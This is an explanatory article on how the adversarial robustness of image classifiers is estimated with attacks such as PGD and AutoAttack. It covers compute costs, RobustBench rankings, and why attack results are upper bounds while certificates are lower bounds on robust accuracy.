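# Estimating the Lower Bound of Adversarial Robustness with Efficient Adaptive Attacks

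## How robust accuracy is measured and what it costs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks. Someone with a copy of such a network can alter a picture of a cat so slightly that anyone looking at it still sees a cat, but the network returns "truck". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to return the right label despite such alterations. Researchers measure it by attacking the network on a set of test images and counting the images it still labels correctly.

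Most of the numbers that follow come from CIFAR-10, a dataset with 10,000 small colour test photographs in ten classes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes one ordinary network that labels 94.78% of these photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may shift each colour value by about 3% of its range. The leaderboard's top network, which was trained on adversarial examples, drops from 93.68% to 73.71%.

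That 73.71% is an estimate, and it depends on the attack. An attack searches the allowed alterations of an image for an adversarial example. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on that image, but a search that finds none may have missed one. A weak attack therefore makes a network look more robust than it is. Stronger attacks have usually needed more computing, in some cases several days on one processor for a single network.

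### Logits, norms and the perturbation budget

A network receives an image as a vector of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its vector *x* contains 3,072 numbers, which most software scales to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The logits are written $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for *K* classes, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

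The margin is the most useful single number for an attacker to watch. It is the logit of the true class *y* minus the highest of the other logits:

$$m(x) = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The network classifies an image correctly as long as the margin is positive, so attacking an image means pushing its margin below zero, where the network misclassifies it.

Without limits, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of a truck, so every robustness figure assumes a threat model, which defines what the attacker knows and may change. The change is usually a perturbation δ added to the image, and its size in some norm is capped at ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded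 the leaderboard, sets ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. These values come from earlier literature, where researchers chose them to be small enough that the image's true label should stay the same.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by eight levels. An attacker with the ℓ∞ budget may move all 3,072 values by eight levels at once, and the Euclidean length of that change is about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget may instead change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither set of allowed images contains the other, so an accuracy under one norm does not translate into an accuracy under the other. Small differences in ε are also worth checking, because several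 older entries on the leaderboard carry a note that they used 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

The setting is white-box, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. This deliberately favours the attacker, since a defence that works only while its details stay secret is hard to rely on.

Under a given threat model, the true robust accuracy of a network is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. There are too many perturbations to try them all. If each of 3,072 values can take any of 17 whole levels, the allowed set around one picture holds roughly $10^{3780}$ images. Other exact methods are also limited, because the exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Researchers therefore use an attack estimate, which is the share of images still labelled correctly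 after a particular attack. In the attack literature, the "lower bound of robustness" is the lowest accuracy that any allowed attack could reach. This equals the true robust accuracy, so an attack estimate is never below it, and stronger attacks bring the estimate closer to it.

### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks in use descend from projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly on the image. The common choice is the cross-entropy, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, which grows as the probability of the true class shrinks. The attack then repeats one update:

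$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after *t* steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, because an ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately and so moving one leaves just as much room for the others. The step size α is the distance each value moves. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set by clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range for an image. This update increases the loss; the word "descent" comes from ordinary optimisation, where the aim is to reduce it. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack replaces the sign with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection moves any point outside the allowed set straight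 back towards the original.

A toy case shows the mechanics. Take an image of two pixels, with brightness 100 and 5 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 6. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is

$$m = 0.55 - 0.05\,(p_1 - 100) + 0.04\,(p_2 - 5)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two brightness values. With two classes the cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, so it rises whenever the margin falls. Brightening the first pixel lowers the margin, and so does darkening the second, which makes the sign of the gradient (+1, −1) everywhere.

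| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.455 |
| Step 1, before clipping | 106 | −1 | | |
| Step 1, after clipping | 106 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| Step 2, before clipping | 112 | −6 | | |
| Step 2, after clipping | 108 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.718 |

In the first step, the second pixel would fall below 0 (black), so the projection sets it to 0. The budget alone would have allowed −3, but pixel values can't be negative. In the second step, the first pixel exceeds the budget, and the projection resets it to 108. The margin is now negative, so the attack has succeeded.

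This toy network is linear, so (108, 0) is the worst point in the allowed region, and an attack that failed there would have shown that no allowed point breaks the network. Real networks are nonlinear. Their gradient changes direction as the image changes, and PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one exists elsewhere in the allowed region. The usual remedy is a restart, which runs PGD again on the same image from another starting point, typically a random one within the budget. The image counts as broken if any run breaks it.

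Even in the toy case, a step size of α = 2 doubles the computation, because the attack needs four steps to reach the same corner. Each step takes one forward pass, which evaluates the network, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, estimate that the usual 20 to 100 steps take roughly 40 to 200 times as much computation as classifying the image. Restarts multiply this again, but not equally for every image. An attack can stop working on an image as soon as it succeeds, so most of the computation goes to images on which it never succeeds.

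### AutoAttack

Whoever runs PGD must choose the step size and the loss, and a poor choice of either can inflate the estimate of robust accuracy by tens of percentage points. That person often invented the defence being tested, and so has little incentive to look for settings that strengthen the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning. It combines two new versions of PGD that set their own step size with two existing attacks that work on different principles, and it fixes every remaining setting. AutoAttack has been the standard robustness test since 2020.

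#### APGD with cross-entropy

The first part is Auto-PGD, or APGD, on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a large step of 2ε, which is 16 levels in the running case and would have reached the corner of the two-pixel example in one move. It checks its progress at fixed iterations, which get closer together later in the run, and halves the step if progress has stalled. In a run of 100 iterations, the checks are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

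At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if the loss has risen on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint. At iteration 22, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps. It does the same if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss so far has not improved since, which can happen when the attack is cycling. After a halving, APGD continues from the best point found so far. The run therefore begins as a coarse exploration of the allowed set and ends as a fine local search, and the user has to choose only the number of iterations. APGD also uses momentum, giving the new step a weight of 0.75 and the previous displacement a weight of 0.25.

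Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was modest, as APGD reduced accuracy to 54.00% and the most reliable fixed setting reduced it to 54.84%. For someone testing a single new network, the larger benefit is probably not having to find out which of the six settings works best.

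#### APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio

The second part keeps the APGD procedure but changes the loss, because cross-entropy has a flaw that changing the step size cannot fix. Suppose a network gives the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the true class first. The softmax makes the true class about 86% likely, and the gradient is usable. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the network still gives every image the same label, so its robustness is unchanged. But the probabilities of the wrong classes are now about $10^{-87}$ or less, too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use. The computer rounds them to zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to move in.

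Croce and Hein replace the cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{m(x)}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the margin defined earlier, the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. In the denominator, $z_{\pi_1}$ is the largest logit and $z_{\pi_3}$ the third largest. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant leaves the loss unchanged because the constant cancels. In the example, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5 before the rescaling and −200/400 = −0.5 after it. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, since the numerator and denominator are both differences between logits. Neither change affects which class the model predicts.

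On one CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% ordinary accuracy, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, which would have been an exceptional result for a defence at the time. APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Croce and Hein showed that just dividing the network's logits by a constant made plain PGD on cross-entropy far more effective. Cases like this, where gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist, are called gradient masking.

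AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss to push the image towards a chosen wrong class *t*. This form has $z_y - z_t$ in the numerator and $z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2$ in the denominator. The denominator has to change because the old one would make the loss constant at −1 when the target is the third-ranked class. The attack runs 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes.

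#### FAB and Square

The other two parts are for cases where both versions of APGD fail. APGD searches within the budget for the highest loss, whereas FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with no limit on its size. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, computes the nearest point on it, and moves there with a bias towards the original image. If the smallest perturbation it finds fits within ε, the attack succeeds. AutoAttack runs FAB against nine target classes too, with 100 iterations for each.

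Square Attack is a black-box attack, so it uses no gradients and only submits images and reads the network's scores. It picks a square patch of the image at random, changes the colours in it within the budget, and keeps the change if the network's loss increases. The patches shrink as the attack goes on. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image. Random search is inefficient when a network's gradients are reliable, but a defence can't stop it by spoiling them.

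#### Counting the broken images

An image counts as broken if any one of the four parts breaks it, because robust accuracy requires the network to be right under every allowed perturbation. AutoAttack can therefore apply its parts in sequence, each only to the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate this in the package notes of *RobustBench* on 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the network gets 46 right. APGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of those and leaves 27. APGD with the DLR loss then attacks only the 27 and breaks one more, so the estimate after both is 26 out of 50, or 52%. Simple PGD gave an estimate of 58% on the same 50 images.

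The attacks in AutoAttack often fail on different images, and when they do, accuracy under the full ensemble is lower than under any single attack. In the 2020 evaluation, one network kept 59.09% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, 33.61% under APGD with the DLR loss, 31.19% under FAB and 64.22% under Square, but only 29.35% under the full ensemble. The accuracy originally reported for this defence was 58.6%.

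That network was an extreme case, but overestimates were common. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks with deterministic defences and got a lower accuracy than the original papers for all but one. On 13 networks the drop exceeded ten percentage points. For the one exception, the original paper had reported 52.81%, only 0.03 points below AutoAttack's 52.84%, using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. An image that survives that attack takes up to 36,000 forward passes and as many backward passes.

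### Where the compute goes

AutoAttack needs much less computation than 180 restarts, but it still needs a lot. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted its passes per image and also ran each of its parts separately. The figures below are for a CIFAR-10 WRN-28-10, a 28-layer wide residual network that is a common mid-sized choice in this field.

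| Attack | Accuracy left | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, complete | 67.73% | 5,344 | 1,322 |
| APGD with cross-entropy, alone | 70.36% | 378 | 378 |
| APGD with the DLR loss, alone | 67.78% | 649 | 642 |
| FAB, alone | 68.26% | 1,299 | 639 |
| Square, alone | 74.05% | 3,873 | 0 |

Square is the weakest of the four attacks on this network and uses by far the most forward passes. APGD with the DLR loss comes within 0.05 points of the full AutoAttack result with about an eighth of the forward passes and half of the backward passes.

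The four single rows add up to more than the first row because each attack, when run alone, covers the whole test set. This is a separate mode in *AutoAttack*, the code that Croce and Hein released in 2020. In the normal sequence, the later attacks run only on images that survived the earlier ones. The row for APGD with cross-entropy also averages more than the 100 iterations it gets in the standard version, so the standalone run presumably had restarts. Square's share of a normal AutoAttack run therefore has to be calculated. About 67.7% of the images reach Square and survive it, at 5,000 tries each, which comes to about 3,390 forward passes per test image, or 63% of AutoAttack's total.

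A separate experiment supports this figure. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) added the parts of AutoAttack one at a time and recorded the running totals on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On another WRN-28-10, the average number of forward and backward passes combined rose from 196 with the first part to 1,440 with the second, 3,290 with FAB and 6,683 with Square. Square added 3,393 passes, almost exactly what the calculation predicts, and took 1,191 of the 2,449 seconds of running time. The network misclassified 28.6% of the images after the first part and 32.2% after the second, and adding FAB and Square did not change that percentage.

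Results were similar on two other robust networks in the same study, where FAB and Square together broke at most one or two more images in a thousand. On a fourth network, whose defence masks gradients, Square raised the share of wrong answers from 75.6% to 86.5%. On most leaderboard networks, Square breaks no additional images. Melis and colleagues conclude that the two APGD attacks are enough for ordinary robust networks and that the complete set should be kept for when gradient masking is suspected.

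Pan and colleagues propose an attack that lets the perturbation exceed ε for a while during the search. On the network in the table, it needs 104 forward and 62 backward passes per image, so they report a speedup over AutoAttack of 51 times in forward passes and 21 times in backward passes. Their averages over 105 networks, 38.3 and 15.9, show the same gap. The gap comes from Square, which accounts for 3,390 of AutoAttack's 5,344 forward passes. Without Square, AutoAttack would use about 1,950, which is 19 times as many as the new attack needs. Roughly two thirds of the forward passes saved are thus passes that any purely gradient-based attack would save by leaving Square out, however it searched. The backward-pass ratio is the fairer measure of a better search, because Square uses no backward passes.

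APGD with the DLR loss, the best single part of AutoAttack, is an even stricter baseline. Compared with it, the new attack uses about 6 times fewer forward passes and 10 times fewer backward passes, and it lowers accuracy slightly further, to 67.55% from 67.78%. This is a real advance, though the savings are much smaller than the factor of 51.

Running time depends mostly on the size of the network. Pan and colleagues put a complete AutoAttack run on a single NVIDIA V100 graphics processor at 114.6 and 177.0 hours for the two networks that then led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, or about 41 and 64 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The attack on the first network averages 5,810 forward and 1,431 backward passes, less than a tenth more than for the WRN-28-10 above, but each pass takes much longer in a larger network.

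More robust networks also take more computation to evaluate, because an image that resists each attack has to go through all of them. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the leading network still classifies only 42.67% of images correctly under AutoAttack, and the average falls to 3,351 forward and 844 backward passes per image. The networks that most deserve careful evaluation therefore require the most computation, and a laboratory that wants to test every checkpoint of a training run, or every variant of a defence, will not use AutoAttack to do it.

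### RobustBench in 2026

AutoAttack owes much of its standing to RobustBench, which uses it as a standard test for comparing networks. The RobustBench maintainers run this test themselves on each network they accept. To be accepted, a network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output every time for the same image, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules mostly make gradient attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably across them. The rules exclude even good defences of these kinds, which Croce and colleagues acknowledge may bias the leaderboard.

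*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool. However, the leaderboard ranks entries by their best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation has produced. This figure has its own column beside the AutoAttack result.

For most networks the two columns agree to within a few hundredths of a point. Where they disagree, the difference can decide the ranking, as the top of the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ showed in April 2026:

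| Rank on RobustBench | Network | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16, adversarially trained | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse added | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WRN-82-8, adversarially trained | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 7 | A different network with MeanSparse added | 72.08% | 68.94% |

MeanSparse is an operation inserted into a network after training. A network with MeanSparse would hold first place by more than a point and a half if judged by AutoAttack alone. The lower figures used for ranking come from APGD, modified to use a smooth substitute for the inserted operation during the backward pass. Pan and colleagues timed the evaluation of the entry now in seventh place at 177.0 hours when it ranked second, and the resulting figure was about three points too high. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, the second-ranked network also uses MeanSparse, and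 its robust accuracy falls from 44.78% under AutoAttack to 42.25% under the modified attack.

The leaderboard's "best known" column lists the lowest robust accuracy its maintainers have entered, which may not be the lowest published. For example, Pan and colleagues brought the first-ranked CIFAR-10 network down to 73.59% in 2025, but the leaderboard still showed 73.71% in April 2026. Anyone who needs the tightest available figure for a particular network should also search the attack literature.

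The computation required also affects the results researchers report outside the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests on a fixed quarter of the test images, citing limited computing resources, and uses the two APGD attacks and Square but not FAB. It reports that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's for the same networks.

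## What an attack proves and what it leaves open

AutoAttack's result of 73.71% accuracy for the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench proves that at least 2,629 of the 10,000 test images are vulnerable at a budget of 8/255. The network mislabels 632 of them without any perturbation, and for each of the other 1,997 the attack found an altered image that the network mislabels. The result proves nothing about the remaining 7,371 images. At least twelve of those are vulnerable, since the attack by Pan and colleagues lowered the same network's accuracy to 73.59%.

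An adversarial example is a witness, meaning that it proves on its own that a perturbation of its size can fool the network on that image. Anyone who has the network can check it by measuring the perturbation, confirming that the colour values are valid and running the network once. The proof holds even if the attack that produced it was slow, lucky or badly programmed. A failed search leaves nothing to check, however many attempts it made. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing.

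### The inequality, image by image

Fix the network, the test images, the norm and ε. For a test image *x*, let *S(x)* be the set of all valid images within ε of it, including *x* itself. Three yes-or-no values describe the state of each image:

- *r(x)* = 1 if the network gives the right label on everything in *S(x)*, and 0 otherwise.
- *a(x)* = 1 if the attack found nothing in *S(x)* that the network mislabels, and 0 otherwise.
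- *c(x)* = 1 if someone has proved that the network gives the right label on everything in *S(x)*, and 0 otherwise.

If *c* = 1 then *r* = 1, because a correct proof has a true conclusion. If *r* = 1 then *a* = 1, because there is nothing for the attack to find. So *c* ≤ *r* ≤ *a* holds for every image, and averaging over the *n* test images gives

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x c(x)}_{\text{certified accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x r(x)}_{\text{true robust accuracy}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_x a(x)}_{\text{attack estimate}}$$

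*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) describes the left-hand side as a guarantee that accuracy cannot fall below the certified figure, however an attacker within the budget alters the images. The right-hand side gives no such guarantee.

Neither implication holds in reverse. An image can have *a* = 1 and *r* = 0 if the attack missed an adversarial example, or *r* = 1 and *c* = 0 if the proof method was too weak. Images with *a* = 1 and *c* = 0 are undecided, and their share of the test set equals the gap between the attack estimate and the certified accuracy. These results concern one fixed set of images, and what they imply for new images is a separate statistical question.

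### An attack that does nothing

An attack that returns every image unchanged succeeds only on images the network already misclassifies, so its estimate of robust accuracy is the ordinary accuracy, 93.68% for the network above. This is a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy because the attacker is allowed to submit the unchanged image. The estimate takes only one forward pass per image, but it is almost useless because the bound is so loose. Any attack gives a valid upper bound, and stronger attacks use more computation to tighten it.

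The accuracy a network keeps under an attack is a valid upper bound on its robust accuracy, but it can be far above the true value. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran several attacks on about 50 defended networks. One network had an ordinary accuracy of 90.84%, and its inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 77.68%. PGD with 100 iterations per image lowered that figure to 52.77%. ODI, which starts PGD from points that change the network's outputs as much as possible, lowered it to 19.73% with the same number of iterations. AutoAttack lowered it to 1.35%, and A³, the paper's new attack, to 0.89%.

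### Two readings of "lower bound"

Liu and colleagues use "lower bound of robustness" as the attack literature does, to mean the floor that accuracy falls towards under attack, but they also limit the number of iterations. With that limit, the floor may be higher than the true robust accuracy and depends on which attacks one considers, since an attack that happened to start on the right perturbations would need no iterations.

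In the literature on proofs, a lower bound on robust accuracy is a number that provably lies below the true value. Certified accuracy is a lower bound in this sense. Carlini and colleagues use the term this way and say that attacks give an upper bound of robustness. Calling the output of an attack "the lower bound" conflicts with this usage. On one CIFAR-10 network, A³ lowered the estimate from AutoAttack's 54.92% to 54.76%. The new figure is a smaller upper bound, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 54.76% and could be lower.

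Part of the confusion arises because some papers count errors and others count correct answers. If at most 54.76% of the images are robust, then at least 45.24% are vulnerable, so the same attack result is a lower bound on the share of vulnerable images. Goodfellow (2018) makes the argument in terms of errors in *New CleverHans Feature*. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) does too, plotting PGD as the lower bound on error and certificates as the upper bound.

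| | Robust accuracy | Share of vulnerable images |
|---|---|---|
| An attack gives | an upper bound | a lower bound |
| A certificate gives | a lower bound | an upper bound |

The 45.24% includes the 12.89% of images that this network mislabels without any perturbation. Some papers report success only among images that the network classified correctly before the attack. For this network, that rate is 32.35 out of 87.11, or 37.1%. Subtracting it from 100% gives 62.9%, which is not the network's robust accuracy on the full test set.

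### Networks with a known answer

Researchers have computed the middle term of the inequality exactly for a few small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did so for classifiers of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. For every test image, they found either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. The table converts their error rates for one small architecture into accuracies. Each row describes a separate network, trained and tested at the same ε, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

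| ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary accuracy | PGD estimate | True robust accuracy | Earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

The columns are in the order the inequality requires, but the gaps between them vary a lot. At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 vulnerable images in 10,000, so its estimate was nearly right. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976. A reader couldn't tell these two cases apart from the PGD results alone. The certificates from the earlier method also loosened, from 1.44 points below the true value to 13.51 points below it.

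More often, the true value is known only to lie within an interval. Croce and Hein evaluated an MNIST network trained to be easy to certify. Its certified accuracy is 93.32% and AutoAttack left it at 93.96%, so 64 images remain undecided. The attack in the paper that introduced the network had left it at 96.38%, which would have left nearly five times as many images undecided.

### Smallest distances and the robustness curve

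Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was much more likely to miss an image whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is worth measuring directly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "minimum-norm attacks" for attacks that search for this distance, such as FAB, and "fixed-budget attacks" for those that search within a set ε, such as PGD.

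Write $d^*(x)$ for the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network mislabel *x*, with $d^*(x) = 0$ if the network is wrong already. A minimum-norm attack returns a perturbation of some size $d(x)$ that does cause an error. Since $d^*(x)$ is the smallest size among all such perturbations, and the attack has found one of them,

$$d(x) \ge d^*(x)$$

If the attack finds no adversarial example, $d(x)$ counts as infinite and the inequality still holds. The distance an attack reports is thus an upper bound on the true smallest distance, and a better attack lowers this bound.

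The robustness curve collects these distances for a whole test set. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the ideal curve and the measured one as

$$\rho^*(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{x : d^*(x) > \varepsilon\}\big| \qquad\qquad \rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\big|\{x : d(x) > \varepsilon\}\big|$$

where the bars count the images in the set. The ideal curve gives the true robust accuracy at every budget, and the measured curve never lies below it. Both start at the ordinary accuracy when ε = 0. A single run of a minimum-norm attack yields the entire measured curve, because one only has to sort the distances and count. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε. For such attacks *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a binary search on each image to find the smallest ε at which the attack works.

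An adversarial example found within a budget of 5 levels out of 255 is also valid at every larger budget, and a proof of robustness at 8 levels also covers every smaller one, so a correct robustness curve can never rise as ε grows. Carlini and colleagues use this to test attacks. If an attack succeeds less often with a larger budget, something is wrong with it. They also check an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey and no network can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy is still above that level at this budget, the attack's bound is loose, even though the true curve is unknown.

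Curves of different networks can cross. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, used PGD on CIFAR-10 to compare an adversarially trained network with one trained on a provable bound. The adversarially trained network was more accurate at 1/255 (62% to 57%) but less accurate at 4/255 (32% to 43%) and 8/255 (8% to 27%). These accuracies are converted from the paper's error curves, which are lower bounds on the true error because they come from an attack.

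### Ten images worked through

The following made-up example applies two minimum-norm attacks and one method of proof to ten images. All distances are in levels out of 255. The last column gives the largest budget for which the method could prove the image safe.

| Image | True smallest distance | Found by attack A | Found by attack B | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
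| 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 7 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 8 |
| 9 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| 10 | 20 | 22 | 21 | 12 |

The network mislabels image 1 even without an attack, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. At a budget of 8 levels, attack A breaks images 1, 2, 3 and 5, and attack B breaks images 1 to 4, so each leaves an accuracy of 60%. Together they break images 1 to 5, so the attack estimate is 50%. The proofs establish robustness at 8 levels for images 8, 9 and 10, so the certified accuracy is 30%. The true robust accuracy is 40%, because only images 7 to 10 have their nearest adversarial example beyond 8 levels.

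A real evaluator does not have the second column and would know only that robust accuracy lies between 30% and 50%, with images 6 and 7 undecided. Image 6 is vulnerable, but the perturbations found by both attacks exceed the budget, B's by one level. Image 7 is robust, but its proof only covers perturbations of up to 6 levels. At a budget of 4, the same table gives a certified accuracy of 50%, a true robust accuracy of 80% and an attack estimate of 80%. The attacks have found every vulnerable image at that budget, but the evaluator has no way of knowing this.

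### Why shortcuts cannot break the bound

If an image that the network mislabels unperturbed counts as its own witness, the attack estimate is

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of images with a witness}}{n}$$

and every shortcut affects it only through the number of witnesses. Running another attack can add witnesses and cannot remove any. In most empirical work, running twenty tests and keeping the most extreme result would be a serious error. Here it is correct, because each success is a proof and the failures are not evidence against it.

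The best result has to be chosen separately for each image. Reporting only the stronger of attacks A and B would give an accuracy of 60% instead of 50%. Goodfellow gives an extreme case with *n* images and *n* attacks, where each attack breaks a single, different image. The strongest single attack then leaves an accuracy of (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is close to 100% for a large test set, even though every image is vulnerable.

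An attack loses nothing by stopping once it succeeds on an image. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025), the standard PGD code in three widely used libraries does not check for success along the way, so it always runs to the last iteration. Stopping on an image before the attack succeeds misses at most one adversarial example. Doldo and colleagues miss none when they halt PGD at a point it has already visited, because with a fixed step size and no randomness it would repeat the same loop forever. Their estimate is therefore identical to that of the full run. Liu and colleagues instead abandon images whose loss suggests that the attack will fail. This may miss a few successes, but the resulting bound is still valid.

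But an evaluator must still count an abandoned image as a survivor. Suppose the evaluator of the ten images gives up on images 8, 9 and 10. If they count as survivors, the estimate remains 50%. If the evaluator drops them from the test set, two of seven images survive and the estimate becomes 29%, which is below the true robust accuracy of 40%. The inequality fails because the two figures are no longer computed on the same images.

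Faulty attack code can also make the robustness estimate too high, but the estimate is still an upper bound. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in published attack implementations, and they note that many implementations return the last image of a run even if an earlier one was better. Such an attack can find an adversarial example, move away from it and report a failure. An error in a proof is more serious because it can raise the certified accuracy above the true value.

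Upper bounds cannot rank networks, because they may be tight for one network and loose for another. This happened with AutoAttack's bounds for RobustBench's top network and the same network with MeanSparse, which were both valid but in the wrong order. Proving that one network is more robust than another on the same images would require its certified accuracy to exceed the other's attack estimate.

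### What counts as a success

The argument so far assumes that every witness is genuine. Under Croce and Hein's definition, the network must assign a wrong class, the perturbation must be within ε, and the result must lie in the valid range for an image. An evaluator can check all three conditions at the end of a run with one forward pass per image, and should do so on the image in its final form. Saving the image as an ordinary file rounds each colour value to a whole level, which may restore the right label. With a budget of 0.031, equal to 7.905 levels, rounding can also increase a change to 8 levels, which exceeds the budget.

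The check should run on the implementation of the network that the claim is about. Computers round after each operation, so both precision and the order of operations affect the result. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. An image with a margin barely below zero on one machine may therefore have a positive margin on another. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) accept an attack's successes as evidence about a deployed network only if the attack ran on the deployed implementation. The problem is worse for certificates, because current methods prove statements about an idealised network that computes without rounding. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and these misled every verifier they tested.

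Attacks on randomised networks need a different definition of success. Such a network adds noise or makes random choices while classifying, so it can give one image different labels on successive runs, and a single error doesn't prove that the perturbation caused it. Suppose a network errs on 10% of runs whatever the attacker does. An attack that tries 50 perturbations and counts any error as a success will succeed with probability $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99.5%. The reported accuracy would be near zero, although the network is correct on 90% of runs.

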